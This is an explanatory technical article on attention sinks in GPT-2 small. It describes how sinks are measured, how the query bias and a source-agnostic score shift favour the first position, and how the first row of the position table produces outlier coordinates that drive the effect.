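# Attention Sinks in GPT-2: The Circuit Behind Them and Whether Removing Them Works

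## GPT-2's attention and what an attention sink is

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it predicts the next token. A good prediction usually depends on earlier text, and attention brings information forward from that text. At each position, each attention head spreads a total weight of one over the current position and the ones before it, and collects information from each position in proportion to its weight.

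In GPT-2's middle and late layers, more than half of the attention weight goes to the first position of the input, whatever token is there. A position that draws attention in this way is called an attention sink, and most large language models have one. GPT-2 is convenient for studying sinks because it is small, its weights are public, and researchers have already analyzed much of it. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the heads that identify the indirect object of a sentence, and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) studied the first attention layer using only its weights.

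### One layer of GPT-2

GPT-2 comes in four sizes. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers with 25 heads each. From here on, "GPT-2" without a suffix means GPT-2 small, and its layers are numbered 1 to 12.

The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. It looks up one vector $e_i$ for the token at position $i$ and another vector $p_i$ for the position itself, and adds them:

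$$r_i^{(0)} = e_i + p_i$$

Training sets the values in both lookup tables. The position table has 1,024 rows, one for each position in the longest input GPT-2 accepts. The first position therefore has its own vector, $p_1$, which is present in every input the model processes.

The sum $r_i$ is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds the opposite.

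A layer has two parts, attention and then an MLP, and each part reads the stream through a LayerNorm. This step centres the vector and rescales it, coordinate by coordinate:

$$\mathrm{LN}(r)_d = g_d\,\frac{r_d-\mu}{\sigma} + c_d$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's 768 coordinates, and $g$ and $c$ are a learned gain and offset. Write $x_i$ for the normalised vector at position $i$ as it enters attention. Each head $h$ makes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers from it, a query, a key and a value:

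$$q_{i,h}=x_iW_{q,h}+b_{Q,h},\qquad k_{i,h}=x_iW_{k,h}+b_{K,h},\qquad v_{i,h}=x_iW_{v,h}+b_{V,h}$$

The matrices $W$ and the biases $b$ differ from head to head and from layer to layer, but they stay the same for every input. The score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$:

$$s_{i\to j,h}=q_{i,h}\,k_{j,h}^{\top}$$

A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It divides each score by $\sqrt{64}=8$, exponentiates, and divides by the total:

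$$\alpha_{i\to j,h}=\frac{\exp\left(s_{i\to j,h}/8\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(s_{i\to m,h}/8\right)}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Without the mask, the model could look up the token it is supposed to predict. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, $o_{i,h}=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i\to j,h}\,v_{j,h}$, and an output matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers, which are added to the stream. Elhage et al. stress that the heads of a layer work independently and that their outputs add, so it makes sense to study them one at a time.

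After attention, the MLP expands the normalised vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream. It processes each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. After layer 12, the model applies a final LayerNorm and converts the vector into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

The bias $b_{Q,h}$, which many newer models have dropped, adds the same constant vector to every query in a head. It can therefore make some keys score higher no matter which token is attending, and this effect is a large part of GPT-2's sink.

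Because of the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is exactly one in every head, whatever the scores are. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that attention between tokens therefore plays no part in computing its vector. At every layer, the vector at position 1 depends only on its own token and $p_1$.

### Weights that must sum to one

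A softmax cannot give every position zero weight. A head at position 5, for example, must distribute its attention over five positions even when nothing in the text so far is relevant to what it does. The table shows the weights for a few sets of scores that have already been divided by 8.

| Scaled scores at positions 1 to 5 | Attention weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 |
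| −10, −10, −10, −10, −10 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.974, 0.007, 0.007, 0.007, 0.007 |
| 5, 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0.047, 0.000, 0.000, 0.952, 0.000 |

Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights, since only the differences between scores matter. With equal scores, the head mixes in an even average of the earlier positions, which is noise if none of them are relevant. A head that reliably scores position 1 higher than the rest by 5 puts 97% of its weight there by default. When a strong match turns up, as in the last row, the match still gets the most weight.

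*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this explanation. Attention weights must add up to one even when a query matches nothing well, so the surplus has to go somewhere. The paper also explains why the surplus goes to the start of the text. Every later position can attend to the first token, but only positions in the second half can attend to a token halfway through, so training can more easily teach the model to put surplus attention on the first token.

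An attention sink has little effect on the output only if its value vector is small. That seems to hold in GPT-2. Dial (2025), in *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, found that in the intermediate layers of GPT-2 small the first position's keys and values are much shorter than those of other positions. A short key would normally produce a small attention score. Gu and his co-authors studied the same combination, mainly in the newer model LLaMA3-8B, and found that the first key makes up for its length by pointing in nearly the same direction as the queries, unlike the other keys.

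### Sinks and massive activations

Vig and Belinkov (2019) described this pattern in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, before it was called an attention sink. They ran GPT-2 small on Wikipedia sentences to see whether its attention follows grammar. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence, and some heads sent more than 97% there. They called this "null attention", suggested that attention goes to the first token by default when no other token is relevant, and excluded it from the rest of the analysis.

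Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 for the first few tokens in the input to models such as Llama-2. An attention sink is a token that gets a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, includes both conditions in its definition. If an attention head puts 90% of its weight on the first word because that word names the subject of the passage, the word is not a sink.

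Gu and colleagues tested fairly directly whether GPT-2's attention sink depends on the first token's meaning. They fed GPT-2 XL sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. By a measure explained below, 77.0% of its heads had a sink at the first position on natural text, compared with 70.3% on random tokens. Content therefore has some influence, but most of the sink remains when the text is meaningless.

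Massive activations are a separate phenomenon that occurs alongside sinks. An activation is a single coordinate of the residual stream at one position. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. They describe this definition as loose, but the exact threshold matters little because the values in question are far from it. In GPT-2 small, Dial measured one close to 3,000, in coordinate 447. Activations at later positions are typically two orders of magnitude smaller.

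These massive activations occur at different tokens in different models. In LLaMA2-7B they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words like "and" and "of". Sun and his co-authors put GPT-2 in the simplest group, which has them at the starting token only. This makes GPT-2 easier to study than most models, since the sink occurs at only one position.

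These few huge values cause LayerNorm to shrink all the other coordinates to nearly zero. Suppose one coordinate of a 768-number vector is 3,000 and the others are around 1 in size. The large coordinate accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation, which is about $3000/\sqrt{768}\approx 108$. After normalisation (and before the learned gain), that coordinate is about 28, and the others are within a few hundredths of zero. Dial observed a reduction by a factor of roughly 100, which is consistent with this estimate. The vector that attention receives from the first position therefore has a few large entries and almost no information about which token was there.

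### Measuring a sink

The literature uses several measures of how strong a sink is, and they answer somewhat different questions. For GPT-2 small the most careful one comes from Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. They call it BOS-attention, after the beginning-of-sequence token that some models place before the text. It is the average weight that positions in the second half of the input give to position 1, taken over all heads in layers 4 to 11. For their inputs of 40 tokens, that is

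$$\text{BOS-attention}=\frac{1}{8\cdot 12\cdot 20}\sum_{l=4}^{11}\;\sum_{h=1}^{12}\;\sum_{i=21}^{40}\alpha^{(l)}_{i\to 1,h}$$

They averaged this over 300 examples (100 each of film-review sentences, school mathematics problems and programming tasks) and got 0.563, with an uncertainty of 0.004.

Gu and colleagues count heads instead. They first average the attention to position 1 over all $T$ queries in the input, and then ask in what share of the model's heads this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

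$$\bar\alpha^{(l)}_{1,h}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(l)}_{i\to 1,h},\qquad \mathrm{Sink}_1^{\epsilon}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left(\bar\alpha^{(l)}_{1,h}>\epsilon\right)$$

The result is a sink rate. They chose $\epsilon=0.3$ and admit that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. The same count can be made for a single layer, which shows where in the model the sink occurs. Queipo de Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tracked the sink rate layer by layer in six models. The measure is still in use at the end of 2026. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies it, with the same threshold of 0.3, to a type of model that has no ordinary attention.

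| Measure | Positions that attend | Layers | What it gives | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null attention (Vig and Belinkov) | all | all | average weight | 57% in GPT-2 small |
| BOS-attention (Ran-Milo and colleagues) | second half | 4 to 11 | average weight | 0.563 in GPT-2 small |
| Sink rate (Gu and colleagues) | all | all | share of heads above 0.3 | 77.0% in GPT-2 XL |

The 77% for GPT-2 XL is a share of heads, while the other two numbers are shares of attention, so it doesn't mean that GPT-2 XL has a stronger sink than GPT-2 small. The distinction matters when someone tries to remove a sink. If an intervention cuts the attention to position 1 from 0.8 to 0.4 in every head, BOS-attention falls by half but the sink rate stays at 100%. If another intervention cuts it from 0.31 to 0.29 in every head, the sink rate drops from 100% to zero even though attention has barely changed. An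 average is ambiguous too, since 0.56 could mean that all heads have a moderate sink or that slightly more than half have an extreme one. A sensible report would give both numbers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) uses a compromise, an average over later queries and over the heads of one layer with no threshold, which at least keeps the layers separate.

#### Early positions inflate the reading

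Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always one. Each later position can attend only to itself and the positions before it, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first position a weight of $1/i$ from position $i$. That weight averages 0.107 over all 40 queries of a 40-token input, but only 0.034 over the second half. Ran-Milo and colleagues leave out the first half because these early positions raise the average. Their 0.563 is more than sixteen times what an even spread would produce.

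With very short inputs, the effect is large enough to make the threshold measure fail. An indifferent head averages 0.314 over nine tokens, so it would count as a sink at $\epsilon=0.3$. Vig and Belinkov show a real example in GPT-2's first layer, a head that spreads its attention roughly evenly over everything before it. Their sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, a length at which an indifferent head already scores about 14%, so some of their 57% is not due to a sink.

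#### Longer inputs lower the reading

Gu and colleagues found that their sink rate tends to fall as the input gets longer, and that it falls faster for stricter thresholds. Part of the drop comes from the early-position effect weakening, and the rest comes from the softmax. In the example above, a lead of 5 gave position 1 a weight of 0.97 against four competitors. The same lead gives 0.79 against 39 equal competitors and 0.13 against 1,023. Real scores aren't equal, and a real head may well have a larger lead. But sink rates measured at different lengths aren't comparable, so Gu and colleagues recommend fixing the length and suggest 64 tokens. Ran-Milo's group got qualitatively the same results at lengths other than 40. This supports comparing interventions at a single length, but 0.563 may not be the right figure for a full-length document.

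The survey by Su and colleagues gives a criterion that depends even more strongly on length. It adds up the attention each token receives and flags any token whose total is more than $\tau$ times the average total, with $\tau$ set as high as 1,000 in earlier work. Each position's attention weights sum to one, so the average total is always 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of positions in the input. Taken literally, the test with $\tau=1000$ can't flag anything in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, and GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024.

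#### The choice of layers

Sinks are weaker in the early layers and in the last one, so BOS-attention leaves out layers 1 to 3 and layer 12. It therefore measures the sink's strength only in the layers where the sink is stronger. If the four excluded layers gave position 1 no attention, the average over all twelve would be 0.375. The true average is higher, since no layer gives exactly zero, but probably well below the 0.563 average for the eight included layers.

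The close match between 57% in 2019 and 0.563 in 2026 is therefore partly luck. Vig and Belinkov included the weak layers, which lowers the number, and the early positions, which raises it.

#### Prepending a BOS token

GPT-2 has one special token, which marks the end of a text and also serves as a beginning-of-sequence token when people want one. Some studies put it in front of the input and others don't. Dial did, and found that it often takes more than half of the attention from later positions. Gu and colleagues put no such token in front when they measured the sink in models they had trained themselves. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel don't say whether they used one, despite the name of their measure. It probably matters little for their result, because zeroing the embedding of whichever token came first left the reading at 0.561.

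When a special token is prepended, it takes the first position and becomes the sink, while the text's first word moves to position 2 and becomes an ordinary word. Someone who measures attention to "the first word" will then see the sink vanish, although it has only moved to the special token. The effects are less predictable in other models. Sun and colleagues found that prepending a token left massive activations at the same positions in two LLaMA2 models but shifted some of them onto the new token in Mixtral-8x7B. They didn't run this comparison on GPT-2.

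#### Sinks somewhere else

People usually apply all of these measures only to position 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own analysis, since punctuation and other tokens with little meaning can act as local sinks. The risk of missing a sink seems small for an unmodified GPT-2, because its massive activations occur only at the start. The risk is greater once the model is changed, because an intervention that moves the sink to position 5 can produce the same low reading at position 1 as one that removes the sink. This is easy to check, since the formula of Gu and colleagues works for any position $k$ and can be computed at every position to see whether the missing attention has moved elsewhere.

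### Why people want sinks gone

The complaints about sinks are mostly practical. Massive activations interfere with low-precision arithmetic, which saves memory and time by storing numbers coarsely. If an 8-bit format has to reach 3,000, its steps are about 24 apart, and most ordinary activations round to zero. Sinks also complicate cache management, because a system that saves memory by discarding the oldest keys and values discards the ones that receive most of the attention. Attention maps become hard to read when one bright column drowns out the rest, and Vig and Belinkov had to filter that column out. Some researchers also suspect that attention to an empty token is wasted and lowers accuracy. This last complaint is the least certain, since Gu and colleagues leave open whether sinks help or hurt a model's performance on tasks, and MIT HAN Lab, where the term originated, notes that OpenAI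 deliberately built a sink mechanism into its open-weight gpt-oss models.

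## Finding the part of the attention score that favours the first position

To remove GPT-2's sink, we first need to know what raises the first position's attention score. Part of the answer comes from expanding the score, which is a product of two sums, into terms that depend on the attending token and terms that don't.

### Four terms, two of which cancel

Substituting the definitions of the query and the key into the score gives four terms (leaving out the labels for layer and head):

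$$s_{i\to j}=\underbrace{(x_iW_q)(x_jW_k)^{\top}}_{\text{content with content}}+\underbrace{(x_iW_q)\,b_K^{\top}}_{\text{content with key bias}}+\underbrace{b_Q(x_jW_k)^{\top}}_{\text{query bias with key}}+\underbrace{b_Q\,b_K^{\top}}_{\text{bias with bias}}$$

For a given attending position $i$, the second and fourth terms have the same value at every $j$. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both terms cancel. *Multi-Head Attention* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2020) writes out the same expansion and concludes that no attention layer needs its key bias.

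Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) tested this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. They replaced the key biases of RoBERTa-large, a model that reads whole sentences at once, with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy at classifying film reviews stayed at 96.4%. Doing the same to the query biases cut accuracy to 70.1%. They also trained GPT-2 small from scratch, and its average test loss was 2.9251 with key biases and 2.9250 without them.

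That leaves two terms. The content term measures how well the two tokens match, which is what people usually have in mind when they talk about attention. The other is

$$\Delta_j=b_Q\,W_k^{\top}x_j^{\top}$$

Ran-Milo and colleagues call it the source-agnostic shift, where the "source" is the position that attends. It depends on $j$ but not on $i$, so it raises or lowers the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every token that can attend to it. A large $\Delta_1$ would therefore produce a sink whatever the later tokens are.

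The shift also affects attention to tokens that aren't sinks. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* calls it the "self-assertion term" and examines it in GPT-2's first layer. In that layer, its positional part mostly rises with position, so it favours recent tokens over early ones. Its token part tends to be larger for rare words, with a rank correlation with word frequency of −0.68 in one head and −0.31 in another.

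Models also seem to learn to use such a term when the architecture includes one explicitly. In *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026) gave every attention head in some image models an additional score for each token, computed from that token alone. After fine-tuning, this score approximated the average score the token received from all queries, more closely in deeper layers. $\Delta_j$ has the same form, a fixed vector multiplied by $x_j$, but in GPT-2 that vector comes from the query bias and the key matrix rather than from a separate parameter.

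### A sink made by the query bias alone

Take an invented head whose queries and keys have two numbers each, and let both matrices leave their input unchanged. The query is then $x_i+b_Q$ and the key is $x_j+b_K$. Suppose that

$$x_1=(0,3),\quad x_2=(1,0),\quad x_3=(-1,0),\quad x_4=(1,0),\quad b_Q=(0,2),\quad b_K=(5,1)$$

When position 4 attends, the terms are as follows. The weights are the softmax of the totals divided by $\sqrt2$, since the head has two dimensions rather than 64.

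| Position $j$ | Content with content | Content with key bias | Shift $\Delta_j$ | Bias with bias | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.027 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.027 |

Position 1 matches the content of position 4 less well than position 2 does, but it still gets 94% of the attention. Setting $b_Q$ to zero removes the sink and changes the four weights to 0.180, 0.365, 0.089 and 0.365.

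Position 3 has the opposite content, so it ranks the later tokens in reverse order, but it still puts 0.965 of its weight on position 1. The key bias adds 7 to every score when position 4 attends and subtracts 3 from every score when position 3 attends, and neither shift changes the weights.

### Measuring the shift in GPT-2 small

Ran-Milo and colleagues computed $\Delta_j$ in layers 4 to 11 on the same 300 inputs as for BOS-attention. The film reviews come from the SST-2 dataset, the mathematics problems from GSM8K and the programming tasks from HumanEval. They kept only examples with at least 40 tokens and cut each one to 40, so that datasets with longer texts would not count more.

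The raw values of $\Delta_j$ aren't comparable between heads, because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. The measurement therefore re-centres them. For each combination of input, layer and head, it subtracts the smallest of the 40 values from all 40:

$$\tilde\Delta_j=\Delta_j-\min_{m}\Delta_m$$

The lowest position then has a value of zero, and every other position's value is how far it is above the lowest. The 96 heads and 300 inputs give 28,800 values for the first position and about 1.12 million for the other positions.

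The two sets are clearly separate when plotted as histograms. The values for position 1 are much higher, with a long tail that extends past the highest value for any other position. The inputs include prose, arithmetic and code, so the difference is hard to attribute to one kind of text.

The histograms pool all the heads, but softmax compares positions within one head, so the plot can't show how far position 1 leads in each. Suppose that in one head, position 1 shares the attention with about 30 other positions whose scores are equal, roughly the average number for the second half of a 40-token input. To get the observed 0.563 of the attention, position 1 needs a score about 29 higher than the others before the division by 8. The pooled plot doesn't show how many heads reach that lead through the query bias alone. Zeroing the query bias is a more direct check, and it removes somewhat more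 than half of BOS-attention.

### What LayerNorm does to the shift

The formula for $\Delta_j$ looks as if doubling the vector at position $j$ would double its shift. It wouldn't, because $x_j$ has already passed through LayerNorm. Writing this out in terms of the residual stream $r_j$ gives

$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{\sigma_j}\,u\,(r_j-\mu_j)^{\top}+\text{constant},\qquad u=b_Q\,W_k^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$$

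The vector $u$ has 768 numbers and comes entirely from the weights, so each head has one fixed $u$ for all inputs. The gain $g$ makes some coordinates count more than others. The offset $c$ contributes only to the constant, which doesn't affect the softmax. The divisor $\sigma_j$, however, has to be computed for every vector. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) identifies this division as the only part of LayerNorm that can't be merged into neighbouring weights.

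LayerNorm gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$, before applying the gain, so the shift can differ between positions only because their vectors point in different directions. The first position has a larger shift because nearly all of its vector's length lies in a few coordinates (138, 378 and 447), and $u$ tends to be large in those same coordinates.

This also means that making a massive activation larger soon has little effect. If the other coordinates are around 1, normalisation turns a coordinate of 30 into about 20, one of 300 into 27.6, and one of 3,000 into 27.7. By this arithmetic, GPT-2's largest activation could be ten times smaller and still produce almost the same shift.

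In the first layer, the division helps the first position in another way. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* reports that the first position's score is negative before the division, and that the position vector $p_1$ has an exceptionally high variance, which makes $\sigma_1$ large. Dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero. For example, −6 divided by 3 is higher than −4 divided by 1. The paper compares this to an if-then rule that applies only to the first position. In longer inputs, however, the first layer's tendency to attend to recent tokens can outweigh this effect, which is consistent with sinks being weak in that layer.

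The evidence suggests that GPT-2 doesn't need this position-dependent division to have a sink. Baroni and colleagues replaced $\sigma_j$ with a fixed number throughout GPT-2 medium while fine-tuning the model. The first position's vector grows to a length of about 3,600 in the models with LayerNorm, but stays between roughly 300 and 500 in the altered model. The sink rate, again with a threshold of 0.3, fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. A GPT-2 model can therefore keep most of its sinks without an outsized vector at the first position. This doesn't show how the original model works, because the altered model may have developed a partial replacement during fine-tuning.

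### Queries that point the same way

LayerNorm also complicates the meaning of "query bias". Its offset $c$ adds the same vector, $cW_q$, to the query at every position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* adds this vector to $b_Q$ and calls the sum the query bias. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of models, does the same by default in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. The original checkpoint stores $c$ and $b_Q$ separately. Researchers who zero "the query bias" may therefore remove either the whole sum or only $b_Q$, which leaves $cW_q$ in place.

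The same goes for anything else that the vectors at different positions have in common. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, write the average query in a head as the sum of a content part and the bias. In the notation used here,

$$\bar q=\bar x\,W_q+b_Q$$

where $\bar x$ is the average normalised vector over the attending positions. Without the terms that softmax ignores, the score then becomes

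$$s_{i\to j}=\bar q\,W_k^{\top}x_j^{\top}+(x_i-\bar x)\,W_qW_k^{\top}x_j^{\top}$$

Like $\Delta_j$, the first part is the same for every attending token, but it includes the contribution of $\bar x$ as well as that of $b_Q$.

We can modify the two-dimensional example to show the difference. If we set $b_Q$ to zero, give $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ a third coordinate equal to 1, and let $W_q$ turn that coordinate into $(0,2)$ while $W_k$ ignores it, the queries and attention weights at every position after the first stay the same. The source-agnostic shift is now zero everywhere, but the sink is just as strong.

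Dial's 2025 analysis of GPT-2 small suggests that the model's queries have much in common. He began by changing coordinate 447, the first position's largest, just after normalisation. Raising it slightly increased attention to the first position in 99.9% of the combinations of head and attending position from layer 5 onwards. Lowering it reduced that attention.

Raising coordinate 447 moves the first position's key along the row of $W_k$ for that coordinate. This increases the score only if the query has a positive dot product with that row. Such a result therefore requires nearly every query in those layers to meet this condition, whichever token produced it.

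Dial then rotated each head's 64-dimensional space so that this row of $W_k$ pointed along the horizontal axis, scaled every query to length 1, and plotted them all. From layer 5 onwards, almost all the queries pointed to the positive side, and a longer prompt gave a similar picture. The keys of later positions almost all pointed the other way. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe their contribution as connecting this alignment to the term in the score that contains $b_Q$.

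When Dial used the first position's complete key in one plot instead of the single row, the queries in many heads no longer aligned with it, and in the first head of layer 8 most queries had a negative dot product with it. He traced the change of sign to the key bias. The four-term expansion shows that the first position can have a negative score and still score far above the others, because the key bias lowers every position's score equally for a given query.

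Studies on shrinking the key-value cache of long-context models have found similar geometry. *KeyDiff* (2025) reports that most queries in a head lie close to their average direction and most keys close to theirs, and that the two averages point away from each other in every head. Typical keys therefore get low scores, while the few keys that point toward the average query get very large weights. *Q-Filters* (2025) reports that projecting a key onto a single direction in each head is enough to estimate the average score it will receive. In heads without a sink, however, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that queries line up better with ordinary keys than with the sink token's key.

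The queries Dial plotted already include the bias, so the alignment alone doesn't show whether it comes from the bias or the content. He found a reason to suspect the content, because the residual-stream vectors at different positions of GPT-2 often have a cosine similarity above 0.5, whereas unrelated 768-dimensional vectors would be close to zero. An exception was in the last layer, at the fragment "wo" just before "n't", where the model is presumably almost certain of the next token. Godey and colleagues found that a shared component can affect attention even before training. When they added the same vector to every input of an untrained layer, the queries and keys grew longer and the attention became more concentrated.

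These findings suggest that the query bias alone doesn't fully explain GPT-2's sink. This is an inference, since neither Dial nor Ran-Milo's group measured the two parts of the average query separately, but a contribution from content would help explain why much of the sink remains when the query bias is zero. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that in models without query biases, a constant feature passing through $W_q$ could have the same effect, and the algebra also allows this in models with query biases. Unlike a fixed bias, content can change with the context, so individual neurons could act through it to raise or lower attention to the first position.

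The inference could be wrong for some heads. The shared content might work against the bias in those heads, and $\Delta_1$ would then overstate the first position's advantage. One could measure how much each term contributes by computing $\bar x\,W_qW_k^{\top}x_j^{\top}$ alongside $\Delta_j$ for each head and comparing position 1 with the others. This would take only a few extra lines of code.

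## Tracing where the first position's unusual vector comes from

The query bias favours the first position because that position's vector has very large values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. No other token can influence position 1, so those values must come from the first token, from the position vector $p_1$, or from what the early layers do with the two. Zeroing the first token's embedding barely changes the sink, so $p_1$ is the most likely source.

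### The first row of the position table

$p_1$ is unusual even before the first layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* compares the variance of the 768 numbers in each row of GPT-2's position table. Almost all rows have about the same variance, but row 1's is much higher and row 1,024's is much lower. The paper suggests that the last row is undertrained. GPT-2 is never trained to predict a 1,025th token, and no later position can attend to the last one. Row 1,024 therefore shows roughly what a position vector looks like without training, so training probably increased the variance of row 1.

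As described earlier, this variance raises the first position's score in the first attention layer, by an amount that depends on the head and the length of the input. No MLP can contribute to that effect, because attention comes before the MLP in every layer. The heads in layers 4 to 11, where the sink is strong, receive a vector that at least three MLPs have changed.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, had already traced odd coordinates to position vectors in RoBERTa and the closely related BERT. In BERT-base, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of all vectors, and it is an outlier in the first position vector but in no other position vector. They then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and the outliers appeared only in the model with position vectors. That model had a perplexity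 of 4.3, while the other reached only 354.0 (lower is better), so the outliers could also be missing because the second model had learned very little.

In BERT, the outlier is already in the position embedding table and then spreads to every token. GPT-2's huge values stay at one position and depend on how the first layer's MLP transforms $p_1$.

### The effective positional encoding

Ran-Milo and colleagues describe the result of that transformation with a vector they call the effective positional encoding, or EPE:

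$$\mathrm{EPE}_i=p_i+\mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(p_i)$$

Here the first layer's MLP receives the position vector alone. In the real model it receives token and position together, and because it is nonlinear, its output for the sum is not the sum of its outputs. The EPE might therefore describe something that never happens in the model. To check this, they compare it with the difference that the position vector makes when a real token is present. They call this difference the net added positional signal:

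$$N_i=\big[e_i+p_i+\mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(e_i+p_i)\big]-\big[e_i+\mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(e_i)\big]$$

If the MLP were linear and had no biases, $N_i$ would equal $\mathrm{EPE}_i$ for every token. The more the MLP mixes token and position, the more $N_i$ changes from token to token and the less it resembles the EPE.

The EPE should work best at position 1, because leaving out the token matters less when the position vector is large, and $p_1$ has by far the highest variance in the table. In a hypothetical MLP, each hidden unit passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones. If the position vector contributes 3 to one unit and the token contributes −2, the unit's output with the position alone is 3. With the token present, adding the position raises the output from 0 to 1, so the net signal is 1 and the EPE overstates it threefold. If the position contributes 30 instead, the EPE gives 30 and the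 net signal is 28. These errors differ from unit to unit, so they change the vector's direction as well as its length.

Over the same 300 inputs, the median cosine similarity between $\mathrm{EPE}_i$ and $N_i$ is above 0.99 at position 1 and above 0.82 at every position. The lower similarity at later positions may come partly from the MLP's biases, which are part of the EPE but cancel out of the net signal when the MLP is close to linear.

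This comparison leaves out two parts of the first layer, attention and LayerNorm, so Ran-Milo and colleagues also compared $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ with the positional signal of the complete layer. The median similarity fell to 0.76, with 80% of the values between 0.67 and 0.80. Squaring the median gives 0.58, so about 58% of the signal's squared length lies along $\mathrm{EPE}_1$.

This drop is expected because, with LayerNorm in place, removing $p_1$ also changes the divisor $\sigma_1$. The token's part of the normalised vector then has a different size with and without $p_1$, so it no longer cancels in the subtraction. Attention also adds a vector that depends on both the token and the position. The EPE therefore describes very well what the first MLP does with $p_1$ alone, but describes less accurately what the whole first layer adds to the residual stream.

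### Three outlier coordinates

Most of the 768 numbers in $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ are close to zero. To find the exceptions, Ran-Milo and colleagues selected the coordinates whose absolute values were at least three standard deviations above the mean. Only coordinates 138, 378 and 447 qualified, and each is more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

Three of the vector's 768 coordinates are each at least 15 standard deviations from the mean, which is close to the maximum possible. The squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, always add up to 768, and these three coordinates account for at least 675 of that total, or 88%. None of the three can be more than about 17.8 standard deviations from the mean, so their distances from it are fairly similar.

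These three coordinates also largely determine the similarity of 0.99, because cosine similarity gives large coordinates the most influence. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports that in the last layer of GPT-2, a single coordinate accounts for 76% of the average similarity between two randomly chosen tokens. The value of 0.99 therefore mostly means that the EPE and the net signal agree on three coordinates, and it is weaker evidence about the other 765. This is a minor problem for explaining the sink, which depends mainly on those three, but it would be a bigger problem for using the EPE to study how GPT-2 represents position in general.

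The selection rule is also relative, so a coordinate can be 15 standard deviations above the mean at a value of 50 or 3,000, depending on how small the others are. Ran-Milo and colleagues call the three coordinates massive activations of the EPE, but their criterion doesn't establish that the values exceed 100, as the definition by Sun and colleagues requires. This difference matters when comparing their account with Dial's.

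### Alignment with the query bias

Large coordinates attract attention only if they produce a key that scores highly against the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first treated each position's EPE as if it were the input to attention. For every head in layers 4 to 11, they multiplied $\mathrm{EPE}_j$ by the key matrix and computed the cosine similarity of the result with the query bias:

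$$\cos\big(b_{Q,h},\ \mathrm{EPE}_jW_{k,h}\big)$$

The values are concentrated at the high positive end for position 1 and are negative for the other positions. The position signal therefore raises the score of position 1 and tends to lower the scores of the others. This calculation uses only the model's weights and no input text, so the first token's identity can't be responsible for the result.

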